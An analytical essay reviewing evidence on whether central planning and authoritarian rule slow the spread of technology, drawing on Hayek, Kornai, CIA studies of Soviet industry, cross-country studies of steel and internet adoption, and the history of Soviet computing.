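In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners would always lack much of the information they needed. He accepted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but thought most economic decisions also depend on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine stands idle, who has a skill that nobody is using, or which ship is about to sail half empty. To turn such facts into statistics, an official has to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be crucial to a decision.

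Prices let people act on such facts without reporting them. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of buyers use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Each buyer also decides where using less tin does the least harm, which no central office could work out for all of them.

New machinery raises the same difficulty, because its value depends on where it will run. The CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* (1984), a study of how Soviet industry handled imported equipment, gives several examples. Soviet trade officials bought expensive automated furnaces for the iron foundry at the Kama River truck plant, but the foundry's managers had never asked for them and nobody ever installed them. Officials also bought a computerized banking system from France that was useless in the Soviet economy because it had been built for a capitalist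 one. Other imported machines broke down because local steel was too strong or local bronze was too poor.

Faster computers and better statistics would have prevented some of these mistakes, but would have done less about managers who didn't want the centre to know the truth. Soviet enterprises sometimes distorted or withheld information about Western technology because they feared that officials would press them to adopt it.

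Hayek's argument is much weaker for an atomic bomb, because the knowledge needed to build one is mostly scientific and a few experts can hold it. His concession about experts is therefore consistent with the crash programmes that succeeded under central command.

### Firms that never fail

The Hungarian economist János Kornai focused instead on how rarely socialist states let an enterprise go bankrupt. They covered losses with subsidies, easier credit, lower taxes or higher prices, an arrangement he called a "soft budget constraint". A manager who expects a rescue has less reason to cut costs, and therefore less reason to go to the trouble of adopting a new machine.

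Technology also spreads when firms that don't use it fail. If one bakery buys an oven that halves its fuel bill and then cuts its prices, a rival with an old oven must copy it, find some other advantage or close. If the rival closes, its workers and customers move to bakeries that have the new oven. If the state keeps every bakery open, the old ovens stay in use. The CIA found that Soviet factories kept old equipment far longer than Western ones because goods were so scarce that even inefficient plants could sell whatever they made. The resulting mix of old and new plants made it harder to transfer a machine that worked in one factory to another.

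In his 2010 paper *Innovation and Dynamism*, Kornai went further and claimed that capitalism had produced every revolutionary new civilian product, while socialism had at most developed new military ones. That is a little too strong, because the Soviet Union was among the first to make synthetic rubber on a large scale, in the 1930s. His claim is also more about invention than diffusion. The soft budget constraint bears more directly on how fast existing technology spreads.

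Democracies also rescue failing companies. Britain propped up the carmaker British Leyland in the 1970s, and the United States rescued General Motors in 2008 and 2009. In the Soviet Union, though, almost every enterprise could count on a rescue.

### The ratchet effect

Even a hard-working Soviet manager could lose money by modernizing, because planners tended to raise a factory's target for the next year to match its current output. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

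Suppose a factory makes 100 pumps a year and has a target of 100. Its manager earns a yearly bonus of 1,000 roubles for meeting the target, plus 25 roubles for each pump above it, but gets nothing if the factory misses it. A new machine would raise output to 120 pumps a year, but installing it would stop production for three months and cut the first year's output to 75. The table shows the manager's bonus in roubles with the old equipment, with the new machine under a fixed target, and with the new machine under a target that rises to the highest output so far.

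| Year | Old equipment | New machine, target stays at 100 | New machine, target follows output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | **5,000** | **6,000** | **4,500** |

Over five years the new machine gives the country 555 pumps instead of 500. Under the ratchet, the manager who adopts it ends up 500 roubles poorer. Staying in the job longer doesn't help, because from the third year on the bonus is the same as with the old equipment. With a fixed target the machine pays off for the manager, but only from the fourth year, so one who expects to leave before then would still avoid it.

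A gentler ratchet may be enough to discourage the investment. Let planners raise the target each year by a fraction r of the amount by which output exceeded it. The extra bonus is then 500 roubles in the second year, 500(1 − r) in the third, 500(1 − r)² in the fourth, and so on. Over many years the total approaches

500 / r

roubles. The manager gave up 1,000 roubles during installation and can recover more than that only if r is below one half.

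Actual Soviet bonus rules were more complicated, but Gustafson's RAND Corporation study *Selling the Russians the Rope?* (1981) describes managers whose bonuses depended on current output and who faced stiff penalties for missing their targets. Retooling was slow, and the prices of new products rarely covered the cost and risk of introducing them. Gustafson called innovation "uncertain, unprofitable and unnecessary" for most Soviet industries. The CIA reported that some managers ran new equipment below its best rate because they feared higher output would bring more demanding norms. A factory with hidden capacity could also meet its target when supplies arrived late, as they often did.

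American factory workers on piece rates held back output for much the same reason, fearing that management would cut the rate. Market competition also has a ratchet, because once rivals buy the same machine, prices fall and the first buyer's extra profit disappears. But a private owner who refuses to modernize loses customers to those rivals, while the Soviet manager who kept the old equipment still collected 1,000 roubles a year.

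### How slow was Soviet industry?

The best measurements of Soviet delays come from a journal that announced the first industrial use of new inventions. Martens (1991), in *Measuring Soviet Performance in Industrial Innovation*, randomly sampled one entry in ten, giving 1,600 inventions from the 1973–74 issues and 1,323 from the 1981 issues. He measured the time from when the inventor applied to the patent office to when an organization certified that it had put the invention into serial production. The average was 3.7 years in the first sample and 3.5 in the second.

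American and West German organizations put half of their inventions to use in little more than a year, while Soviet organizations took well over two. The CIA cites a 1979 comparison, apparently an earlier study by Martens and John Young. In that comparison, 66 percent of the American inventions were in use after two years, compared with 64 percent of the West German and 23 percent of the Soviet inventions.

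The gap is large, but the studies cover different periods. The German researchers also counted from the invention itself, slightly before the patent application, but this makes the German times a little longer, so it can't explain why the Soviet times were longer still. More importantly, Martens measured only the time until one organization first used an invention. His figures show that Soviet industry was slow to start using inventions, but not how far those inventions spread afterwards.

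Inventions took longer when they moved between organizations. In the 1981 sample, inventions took 2.6 years if they stayed in the facility where they originated and 4.4 years if they moved elsewhere. This may be partly because organizations keep simpler inventions for themselves. But the difference also fits the Soviet practice of putting research and production in separate institutions, often under different ministries, with little reason to help each other.

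Soviet leaders knew about this problem and created scientific-production associations, which joined research institutes and factories under one management. Inventions in these associations took 3.1 years on average in Martens's second sample, slightly less than the overall figure. But according to the CIA, ministries also gave the associations ordinary production quotas and sometimes ordered them to stop experimental work to make up for shortfalls elsewhere.

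The Soviet Union was also slow to start production at factories it imported, even though Western firms had already developed the technology. In a survey of 31 chemical projects cited by the CIA, Soviet buyers took 6.7 years from the first contract inquiry to the start of production, compared with 3.1 to 3.8 years in the West. An import order could need as many as 18 signatures. Construction was slow, and enterprises paid so little interest on capital that they lost little by leaving equipment uninstalled. In 1979 inspectors visited 45 petrochemical complexes and found unprotected equipment awaiting installation at 24 of them.

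Imports helped some Soviet industries. A plant equipped by Fiat made half of the country's passenger cars when it reached full production in 1975. But the CIA judged that imported technology rarely spread through the civilian economy beyond its first users. For instance, engineers at a Moscow institute spent several years trying to copy American oil-well pumps, but industrial officials refused to supply the metals that made the originals durable. The state reserved nickel and similar metals mainly for defence. Giving a few projects priority had helped the bomb programme, but it made ordinary technology harder to spread.

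Gustafson judged technology imports by whether the receiving country could spread them beyond "one or two showcase locations" and then improve on them. He concluded that the Soviet record was poor in most civilian industries. Much of what Soviet officials reported as innovation was designs of which factories never made more than ten copies.

One of his own cases shows how the state could do better. In 1971 it decided to build its own machines for making tiny precision bearings, which it had been importing. By the end of 1976, workers had built ten by hand. A high-level group then coordinated the institutes and factories, and the ministry provided extra money and excused the main factory from some of its other production. Annual output reached 209 machines in 1978 and 234 in 1979. Excusing the factory from other work removed the penalty that made managers avoid new machinery, but a ministry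 can't do that for every factory without giving up its production plan.

High priority had the same effect on imports. Equipment for defence and energy projects usually arrived and went into use promptly, because officials paid on time, guaranteed delivery and let future users join the negotiations. Martens's evidence on defence is more mixed. Defence industries were faster than civilian machine builders in his first sample (3.3 years against 3.8), but not in his second. His data exclude classified inventions and the ministries responsible for nuclear weapons and missiles, where any advantage of priority was probably greatest.

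Most of this evidence comes from Americans writing for their own government during the Cold War, and the chemical survey relied on what Western suppliers remembered. But those Americans had little reason to make the Soviet Union look harmless, and the Soviet press complained about the same delays. Output targets, guaranteed rescues and supply by allocation are features of central planning, so the findings count much less against an authoritarian government whose firms compete and can go bankrupt.

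### When states help and private firms obstruct

Governments can help technologies spread, despite the failures of Soviet planning. Firms often underinvest in training because a rival can hire the workers once they have learned the skill. A government can pay for the training, as the US Congress did through the land-grant colleges. It can also fund power lines and other things a technology depends on that no single user would pay for. The historian Victor Seow, another of Ding's reviewers, notes that governments in Ding's cases actively build the systems that spread technology. Ding recommends "innovation vouchers", subsidies that small firms can spend on help from universities, research institutes or more advanced companies. Because the firm decides what help it needs, vouchers avoid much of Hayek's problem.

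Standards are harder for governments to get right. A government can save years of uncertainty by settling a dispute between incompatible designs, but if it chooses too early, it may impose a design that is soon out of date. The economic historian Paul David called a government in this position a "blind giant", because its power is greatest when it knows least about the technology. Ding therefore prefers industry-led standards, although rival firms can spend years fighting over whose design becomes the standard.

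The advantages of backwardness can help a latecomer spread technology quickly under any economic system. Suppose an old machine costs $8 per unit of output to run, and a new one costs $6 to run plus $3 to buy. A firm that already owns the old machine does better to keep it, because switching would raise its cost from $8 to $9. A firm with no machine would pay $11 to buy and run the old type, so it chooses the new one at $9. America's position as a latecomer may explain part of its success after 1860, since it could borrow freely from British and German science. But the Soviet Union was also a latecomer with access to foreign machines, and it still spread them slowly.

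Private companies can obstruct new technology as well. Until 1968 AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, could forbid its customers to connect other firms' equipment to its lines. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, writing in the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, fault Ding for paying too little attention to political barriers of this kind, and cite the current effort by the Trump administration and Congress to block renewable energy. Ding accepts that the politics needs more study, and adds that diffusion attracts weak support because its benefits are spread thinly over many industries, whereas a policy for one leading sector has a small group of winners who will lobby for it.

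A ruler who faces no elections is not necessarily better placed to override such lobbies. Under central planning, the established producers were part of the state, and the ministries that ran the old plants also decided whether to replace them. AT&T lost its power over telephone equipment because a small Texas company, Carter Electronics, sued it and a federal regulator ruled against AT&T. A Soviet inventor whose ministry refused a new device had no independent court or regulator to turn to and could not start a rival firm.

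## What do comparisons across countries show?

Soviet industry may have been slow to adopt new technology for reasons peculiar to the Soviet Union, such as its huge military budget. Comparing many countries is a better test of whether central planning or authoritarian rule slows the spread of technology. Steel is a good first case because planned and market economies in the 1950s all had to choose between the same two types of furnace, one old and one new.

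### Steel furnaces in 28 countries

In 1952, an Austrian company first ran the basic oxygen furnace commercially. It blows pure oxygen into molten iron and refines a batch in under an hour. The open-hearth furnaces that made most steel at the time needed many hours. Tarr (1980), in *On the Explanation of the Efficient Diffusion of Technology Across Nations*, compared how well 28 countries had chosen between the two.

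He could not simply rank countries by their share of oxygen steel. For a company building a new plant, the oxygen furnace was clearly cheaper, and Tarr thought nobody should have built another open hearth after 1956. But a company that had just paid for a modern open hearth did better to keep using it, so a slow-growing industry could have a low share of oxygen steel and still have made sensible decisions. Tarr looked instead at what countries did when they expanded:

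index = 100 × (growth in oxygen-furnace output) / (growth in total steel output)

The score is steel output from new oxygen furnaces as a percentage of the growth in total steel output. A country that raises its output by 10 million tonnes, 8 million of them from new oxygen furnaces, scores 80. Between 1964 and 1974, the average score was about 100 in market economies and 33 in centrally planned ones. West Germany scored 198 and East Germany 14.

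Scores rise above 100 when companies replace old furnaces as well as adding new ones. Suppose a country closes open hearths that made 20 million tonnes and builds oxygen furnaces that make 30 million. Total output grows by only 10 million tonnes, so the score is 300. The United States scored 356, partly for this reason. Such scores inflate the average for market economies. Capping every country at 100 would lower it to roughly 70, still about twice the average for planned economies.

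Tarr also tried to determine whether planning or state ownership was to blame, since governments owned steel companies in many market economies too. He could not settle the question with his data. All eight planned economies had wholly state-owned steel industries, so the estimates depended heavily on a few market economies, and they differed between periods. In 1956–64 planning lowered a country's score by about 50 points, while ownership made no clear difference. In 1964–74 state ownership appeared to account for all of the reduction in scores, largely because the five top scorers had almost no state-owned steel. Replacement had inflated those five countries' scores, and Tarr suspected that correcting for it would weaken the ownership effect. Austria is another reason to doubt that ownership was the main problem, because its government controlled 98 percent of steelmaking and the country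 still scored close to 100 in both periods.

Soviet steelmaking shows how planning could delay the adoption of a new technology. Soviet engineers were making steel commercially with a version of the oxygen process by 1956, but the seven-year plan for 1959–65 still assigned 79 percent of new steelmaking capacity to open hearths. A. F. Myrtsymov, the Soviet delegate to a United Nations steel committee, criticized the plan in a trade journal in January 1961. A year later he could quote the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in his support, whereas an American steel company could have changed furnaces without involving the president.

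Soviet steelmakers were even slower with continuous casting, which turns molten steel directly into slabs or bars and avoids reheating and rolling ingots. On the same kind of index for 1969–74, the Soviet Union scored 12 and Japan 76. Tarr's figures average about 11 for the planned economies and 53 for the market ones. By 1980 Soviet plants continuously cast 10.7 percent of their steel and Japanese plants 59 percent, although the Soviet Union had begun earlier. But the Netherlands and Luxembourg, both market economies, scored zero in 1969–74, and some types of steel were still difficult to cast this way.

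These results are stronger evidence about planning than about authoritarian rule. Brazil and Spain, which were market economies under authoritarian governments in those years, scored 13 and 31 for casting. Both scores were below the market average, but both countries were also poorer than most other market economies, and two countries are too few to separate the effects of regime and income.

### A technology that rulers feared

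The internet offers a more direct test of whether regime type affects technology adoption, because authoritarian rulers had a reason to dislike the technology itself. In *The Digital Divide* (2005), the political scientist Helen Milner studied its spread between 1991 and 2001. In 2000, 12 percent of the population was online in the average democracy, compared with 2 percent in the average authoritarian state. Much of this gap came from differences in income, as the averages for countries at similar levels of development show.

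| Income group, 2000 | Democracies, percent online | Authoritarian states, percent online |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Middle | 6 | 2 |
| High | nearly 30 | 17 |

Milner measured regimes on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 for a complete autocracy to 10 for a full democracy. The score depends on how openly a country chooses its leader, how far other institutions limit that leader and how freely people can compete for power. For the averages above, she counted only countries scoring 6 or more as democracies, so the authoritarian column includes some partly democratic governments.

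In her main test, she follows countries over time and adjusts for income, population and urbanization, and in some versions for telephone lines. Each point toward democracy on the Polity scale was associated with about 3 percent more internet users, so a country at the democratic end would have roughly twice as many users as a similar country at the autocratic end. But internet use was growing so fast that, by her estimates, this gap equaled only about a year and a half of growth.

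Milner's explanation is that authoritarian rulers had both the motive and the power to hold back the internet, which gives citizens uncensored information and makes it easier to organize against a government. Cuba allowed only a few institutions to connect to the web. Jordan used high taxes and its telephone monopoly to keep prices up, and had fewer than 30,000 people online around 2000. Even a ruler who wanted the internet for its economic benefits could not easily convince private companies that he would leave it alone later, so they had less reason to invest. This account is plausible, but Milner did not include measures of censorship in her statistical tests. The tests show that democracies were ahead, but not how much of their lead came from authoritarian rulers' fear of the internet.

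Stier (2017), in *Internet diffusion and regime type*, compared internet adoption across regimes separately for each year from 1996 to 2013. Democracies were ahead at first, but authoritarian states caught up considerably, and by 2013 the two did not differ significantly. Monarchies were even ahead of democracies. Stier argues that authoritarian governments stopped holding back once the economic benefits outweighed the risk of democratization. They also had time to learn how to filter and monitor the network, which would have lowered that risk.

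Authoritarian states may have caught up partly just because adoption follows an S-shaped curve. A delay of a year or two produces a large gap while adoption in the leading countries is rising fast, but almost none once it levels off. Authoritarian states could therefore have caught up without any change in their rulers' calculations. On either explanation, political fear delayed the internet's spread but did not stop it.

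### Who blocks a new technology?

Rulers may want to stop a technology, but the owners of whatever it replaces have an even clearer motive. In *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2005) tested whether democracy makes it harder for these owners to block it. They used an indirect method because nobody has good records of lobbying over two centuries.

Lobbying against a new technology is only worthwhile if the old one has a chance of surviving. Sending a page from Chicago to New York took ten days by courier and five minutes by telegraph, so no regulation was likely to save the couriers. Steamships, by contrast, were only about 20 percent faster than the best sailing ships as late as 1893, so a modest tax or restriction could have kept sail competitive. If lobbying matters, political institutions should affect technologies like the steamship more than those like the telegraph.

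Comin and Hobijn illustrate the idea with nineteenth-century railways. Boat owners and officials who profited from canal traffic had a reason to oppose the railways, but these groups existed only in countries with waterways.

| | Waterways competed with railways | Few or no competing waterways |
|---|---|---|
| **More autocratic** | China: 829 km of railway by 1899 | Portugal: almost three times as much as China; Spain: 13 times as much |
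| **More democratic** | Belgium: rapid construction | Switzerland: rapid construction |

The contrast is striking because China is about 19 times the size of Spain. Boat owners cannot explain all of it, because many Chinese officials also feared that railways would give foreign powers more control over the country.

Comin and Hobijn's statistical test covers 20 technologies in 23 countries over about two centuries. Nearly all of the countries are rich today. They found that democracy by itself was associated with slightly less use of new technologies when income was held constant. But its effect was significantly more favourable for technologies with a close competitor, as the lobbying theory predicts. Military governments were especially slow to let such technologies spread. Japan's military government, for example, let established cotton spinners restrict their more modern rivals in the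 1930s. From 1935, newly installed spindles faced tighter limits on output than old ones.

Comin and Hobijn estimate that lobbying accounts for about half of the variation in how much countries used technologies that had a close competitor. That figure does not isolate the effect of democracy, because it also includes the effects of military rule, the quality of the courts and the independence of the legislature. Independent legislatures reduced the use of these technologies, apparently because lobbies found them easier to influence. When Comin and Hobijn relied only on changes within countries over time, the extra benefit of democracy fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Their method also depends on judging which technologies had close competitors, but reclassifying the doubtful cases, radio and television, did not change the main result.

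Foreign trade may determine whether a ruling elite wants to block technology. In *Trade Liberalization, Democratization and Technology Adoption*, Cervellati, Naghavi and Toubal (2014) imagine a country whose elite lives off land or mines. If the country trades freely, better manufacturing technology draws workers into factories and raises the wages the elite must pay. The elite then has a reason to block the technology, whereas workers would vote for it. Democracy should therefore help technology adoption most in an economy that is open to trade.

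Cervellati and colleagues used data on 83 technologies in 129 countries from 1980 to 2000. In a simple comparison that did not adjust for income, democracies used a given technology about 2.7 times as intensively as authoritarian states with similar trade policies. When the researchers compared each country with its own past, which removes all lasting differences between countries, the advantage disappeared. Countries that became democratic used technologies about 8 percent less than expected, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

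The average effect differed between open and closed economies. Becoming a democracy lowered the use of technology by about 12 percent in a closed economy and raised it by about 7 percent in an open one, which supports the theory. However, opening to trade lowered the use of technology by about 17 percent under authoritarian rule, and a country that made both changes still ended up about 11 percent below where it would otherwise have been. New democracies often began in an economic crisis, and the study ends in 2000, so it covers many of them for only a few years. The theory also fits some authoritarian states less well than others, such as China, whose leaders rely on manufacturing to sustain their rule and have little reason to protect landowners from it.

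Foreign threats can push any government to overrule people who resist a technology. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, followed 20 major technologies in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They argue that rulers try harder to modernize when power is spread among many rival states, because falling behind is then more dangerous. In 1931, Joseph Stalin gave the danger of falling behind as the reason for Soviet industrialization, and Milner and Solstad trace Sweden's first railways to similar worries.

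In their data, the use of a new technology grew by about 4.3 percent a year on average. When power was one standard deviation less concentrated than average, growth rose to about 5.6 percent. Democracies also adopted faster, and adding income to the model barely changed this. The rounded estimate implies that growth was about 2 percentage points a year faster at the top of the Polity scale than at the bottom, but the unrounded figure could be anywhere from 1 to 3.

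The result on rivalry is less certain than a sample of more than 80,000 observations suggests. The concentration of world power has one value per year, so the study has only 188 yearly values to compare, and many other things changed over those years, including trade and the cost of transport. The result still held when Milner and Solstad analysed the yearly averages alone.

### Does the technology matter more than the government?

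The effect of democracy may also depend on what the technology is for. *Do political regimes matter for technology diffusion?* (Okada and Samreth, 2020) covers 104 technologies in 137 countries between 1901 and 2000. Democracies had an advantage in health and farming technologies, but political regime made no difference to infrastructure, general technologies or those specific to other industries. Democracies may do better in health and farming because voters benefit directly from vaccines and better harvests. The results are evidence against the view that democracies have their greatest advantage in general-purpose technologies.

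In the broadest dataset, the speed of adoption seems to depend on the technology itself. Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, used the Historical Adoption of Technologies (HATCH) dataset. It has 5,990 records, each covering one technology in one country, and they kept the 1,750 that closely followed an S-shaped curve. They measured the steepness of each curve, which is b in the logistic formula given earlier. At the median steepness, a technology takes 27.5 years to climb from 10 to 90 percent of its final level.

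Greene and colleagues found that small, cheap, simple and short-lived technologies spread fastest, as did recent ones. They estimate that the time a technology took to spread fell from about 44 years for the oldest in the data, which dates from 1743, to about seven for the newest, from 2011. State capacity alone explained only 2 percent of the variation in speed. Technologies spread faster in democracies overall, but this did not hold for every kind. Household appliances tended to spread faster in non-democracies and energy technologies in democracies, though individual technologies of both kinds varied. The overall gap may therefore come partly from the mix of technologies recorded in each group of countries.

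Even the best combination of country and technology features explained less than a third of the variation. The steepness of a curve also doesn't measure how high it climbs. A country where a technology quickly reaches 10 percent of households and stops can look faster than one where it slowly reaches everyone, so a diffusion deficit of the kind Ding describes could fail to show up in these figures.

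### How large is the effect of the political regime?

When researchers hold income constant, the effect of regime is much smaller than the raw gap between democracies and authoritarian states. For the early internet, it amounted to a delay of about a year and a half. Milner and Solstad's estimate is potentially larger, since an extra 2 percentage points of annual growth in technology use would leave a country using about 50% more after 20 years. But they compare countries that differ in many ways besides income. Cervellati and colleagues compared countries with their own past and found an average effect close to zero.

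The studies reach different conclusions about whether democracy helps in general. They partly address different questions, since a country's first years after a dictatorship falls may differ from the long-run performance of an established democracy. Several find that the effect varies with trade, the presence of an old industry to protect, or the type of technology. None finds that authoritarian states spread technology faster across the board. The steel results show a wider gap than any of the income-adjusted comparisons of regimes, and that gap was between countries with and without central planning.

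All this evidence concerns technologies in ordinary use, such as telephones, tractors and furnaces. It tests the market view's claim about diffusion, but it is much weaker evidence about how quickly a government can mobilize people and equipment for a single goal.

### Inflated official figures

Most of these comparisons rely on numbers that governments supply. In an authoritarian state, officials' careers may depend on reporting good figures, and there is no free press or opposition to expose false ones.

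In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the economist Luis Martínez used satellite measurements of light at night to check official GDP figures. A country's light generally increases as its economy grows, so if all governments reported honestly, the same increase in light should go with roughly the same increase in reported GDP everywhere. Martínez found that reported GDP rose more in authoritarian states for the same increase in light. He estimated that they overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent, so that true growth of 4 percent is reported as 5.4 percent. After 20 years at these rates, an economy would appear about 30 percent larger than it was.

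Night light is an imperfect measure, since a new bank produces less of it than a new motorway. But differences in economic structure did not explain the gap, and it was wider where governments had more to gain from exaggerating. For example, poor countries can lose access to cheap World Bank loans if their reported income rises too far, and the gap appeared mainly in countries that no longer qualified for these loans.

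Martínez's 35 percent applies to GDP and can't simply be subtracted from counts of telephones or computers. Exaggeration can also distort comparisons of technology in either direction. A government that inflates the number of users makes adoption in its country look faster than it is. If it inflates national income, researchers who adjust for income will compare the country with richer ones, and adoption will look slower than it is. Inflated income figures could therefore explain some of the democratic advantage that remains after adjusting for income.

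Independent counts are the best protection against unreliable official figures. Besides official figures on users, Milner used the number of internet hosts, or computers connected to the network. An automated survey counted these without relying on government reports. It assigned computers to countries by their web addresses, which are sometimes misleading, but the result was the same, with about 3 percent more hosts for each additional point on the Polity scale. Few older technologies have a similar check, and official rates of AI adoption need the same caution.

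False reporting is unlikely to explain the result for steel. If planners exaggerated the output of their new oxygen furnaces, the true scores of the planned economies were even lower. If they exaggerated total steel output, the true scores were higher, but official growth figures would have to be about twice the true growth for the planned average to rise from 33 to 70 once corrected. Market economies average 70 when their scores are capped.

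## Why did Soviet computing fall behind?

In steelmaking, planners only had to pick the better of two furnaces, and they still took years to do it. Computers were harder to plan for, because the technology changed every few years and each bank, factory or laboratory needed something different. Soviet leaders gave computers high priority from the 1960s and spent heavily on them, so neglect alone can't explain why Soviet computing fell behind. Some causes came from central planning, while others could arise in any authoritarian state.

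### Good designs and few machines

Soviet engineers began building computers almost as early as Western engineers did. Sergei Lebedev's team in Kyiv had a small electronic computer running by 1951, and his next machine, the BESM, was the fastest in Europe when completed in 1952. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) still described the logical design of Soviet computers as rather good.

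Soviet factories were much worse at making computers in quantity. They began serial production in 1955, at least three years after American manufacturers, and output stayed low.

| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Total production, 1955–69 | 5,200 | 90,000 |
| Computers in operation, January 1970 | 5,500 | 62,500 |
| Production in 1970 | 800 | 16,000 |

The United States was ahead by a factor of about 11, 17 or 20, depending on the measure. Production totals include machines since scrapped or sold abroad, which helps explain why the American total is well above the number in use. The Soviet total is slightly below the number in use, which is possible only if the country had imported several hundred computers, or if the two counts are inexact or define a computer differently. None of the figures accounts for the computers' size or speed. By the end of 1970 Soviet industry had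 made only 32 BESM-6s, the one large model in production. The BESM-6's processor was fast but could not run at full capacity because the machine had little internal memory, poor tape drives and no magnetic disks.

In the 1950s, planners also planned the industry solely around the needs of scientists and engineers. They recognized the usefulness of data processing only in the early 1960s, when American manufacturers were already selling computers to businesses. Scientific work mostly needs fast arithmetic on modest amounts of data, while a bank or a warehouse needs simple arithmetic on huge files, along with reliable printers and storage. Of the roughly 1,200 Soviet installations the CIA could identify in 1970, research institutes had about half and production organizations about a quarter.

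### Who was responsible for a working computer?

Typically, a research institute designed a computer, a government committee accepted it, and planners assigned it to a factory. The designers paid little attention to how the factory would build it. Workers assembled machines in batches of about 20, with so much handwork that hardly any two Ural-2 computers were alike, and a program written for one might fail on another.

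Factories earned rewards by meeting production targets, so they had little reason to install or repair the computers they delivered. Many customers did this work themselves, and their repairs sometimes altered the circuits, which left even more machines unable to run standard programs. The CIA's analysts noted in 1971 that Soviet industry had too many models in production, although one might expect a command economy to be good at standardizing its products.

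In the 1980s, responsibility for computers was still divided among the Ministry of the Radio Industry, the instrument-making ministry and the Ministry of the Electronics Industry, which all made computers or planned to. In 1985 the radio ministry serviced less than 40 percent of the computers it produced, the instrument ministry less than 12 percent and the electronics ministry none, according to the CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987). Nikita Moiseyev, a senior computer scientist at the Academy of Sciences, complained that computer manufacturers blamed the factories that supplied their components, and those factories blamed suppliers in other ministries.

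A ministry could also both supply another ministry and compete with it. In the early 1980s the electronics ministry decided to make its own minicomputers, which were smaller than mainframes and cheap enough for a single laboratory or workshop. Until then the instrument ministry had made most Soviet minicomputers, and it got its chips mainly, perhaps entirely, from the electronics ministry. An American manufacturer in that position could have bought chips from another supplier.

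### The decision to copy IBM

In the late 1960s Soviet leaders chose to replace this collection of incompatible machines with one family based on the IBM System/360. IBM had announced the System/360 in 1964 as a range of small to large computers that could all run the same programs. Some prominent Soviet computer scientists wanted to develop a domestic design such as the BESM instead. The government announced the new family in 1967, and in 1969 Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined the project. The computers were officially called the Unified System, or ES, but people usually called them Ryad, Russian for "series".

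The largest gain was software. IBM's customers had built up the world's biggest collection of programs, and a compatible computer could run them unchanged. By the mid-1980s the Soviet bloc was using most of the system software that IBM had released before 1978. A single standard also let engineers in several countries work on parts of the same range of computers. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) describes low risk as the most important attraction, since IBM had proved that the design worked and other Western manufacturers had already adapted it successfully.

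Compatibility with IBM software varied with the country that made the computer. An East German Ryad computer loaded an unmodified IBM operating system and ran programs on it without trouble, but Hungarian users failed to run an IBM program on the small ES-1020. The Ryad designers learned more from IBM's published and proprietary documents than from taking apart its computers. Their electronic components differed too much from IBM's for them to copy the circuits directly.

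The main drawback of copying was a delay that recurred with each generation. The first Ryad machines went into production in 1972, when IBM was already delivering the System/370, the successor to the System/360. Ryad's designers then copied the System/370, and users again received their machines seven to eight years after IBM's customers. A country that copies has to wait for the original, study it and then build its own version, so it falls further behind if the leader speeds up. Compatibility also tied future Soviet designs to IBM's decisions. By the 1980s Soviet officials were criticizing their country's reliance on copying, and some feared that domestic research would wither.

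Copying was probably not the main mistake, however. Western and Japanese manufacturers also built IBM-compatible mainframes, and some followed IBM's logical design more closely than the Ryad engineers did. Fujitsu and Hitachi became strong competitors that way. Soviet engineers also kept some of their own designs. Lebedev's former institute in Moscow continued an independent line with the Elbrus, but by 1984 the line still had no model in the class of American supercomputers. A borrowed design could do little to fix the worst Soviet problems, which the CIA judged in 1971 to be in mass production and in helping customers use the machines.

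### The Yerevan memory factory

The Soviet Union could also buy a whole factory, as it did in Yerevan, the capital of Soviet Armenia. A Japanese company built a plant there to make plated-wire memory, which stores data in a thin magnetic film on wires. The company handed over the plant, ready to run, in December 1976, with enough documentation for Soviet engineers to build copies of the plant.

The plant's contracted capacity was 120 million bits a year, more than the plated-wire factories in Japan could make. At that rate it would have produced 180 million bits in its first 18 months, but according to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), it produced fewer than eight million, less than 5 percent of that. Eight million bits is about one megabyte, roughly the main memory of one medium-sized mainframe of the period. CIA analysts attributed the shortfall to the poor quality of Soviet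 metals and found no fault with the Japanese equipment.

The plant produced less than a twentieth of what its builders promised, which is unusual even though new plants often start slowly. Its metal had to come from other Soviet factories, which met their own targets whether or not the wire worked. A Japanese manufacturer with bad metal could have switched suppliers. The buyers had the right machines and instructions, but they could not import the network of reliable suppliers that the Japanese plants depended on.

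The technology was also becoming obsolete. The Japanese firm stopped making plated-wire memory the same year it handed over the plant, because the memory cost about a dollar a bit when most other types cost pennies or less. The purchase may still have made sense for the armed forces, because plated wire keeps its data when the power fails and withstands radiation. American engineers used it in missile guidance.

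### How far behind was the Soviet Union by 1985?

The best estimates of the gap in the 1980s also come from the CIA's 1985 report. The agency's analysts compared when American and Soviet customers first received civilian products that did the same job.

| Technology | American lead in years |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3–5 |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 |
| Minicomputers | 4–6 |
| Mainframes | 7–8 |
| Large software systems with many users | 5–10 |
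| Supercomputers | at least 9 |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 |

These figures show how late the Soviet Union adopted each technology, but the gap in intensity of use was far larger. Manufacturers outside the Communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. CIA analysts suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times lower, or roughly 60,000 to 600,000. This is a rough guess based on fragmentary information, but even the higher figure is only about 1 percent of the non-Communist total.

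The difference was similar in minicomputers. By the end of 1981, almost 100,000 PDP-11s, made by the American company DEC, were in use worldwide. The Soviet Union's main line of minicomputers, the SM series, included copies of the PDP-11, and Soviet officials hoped to produce 1,000 SM machines a year by 1982.

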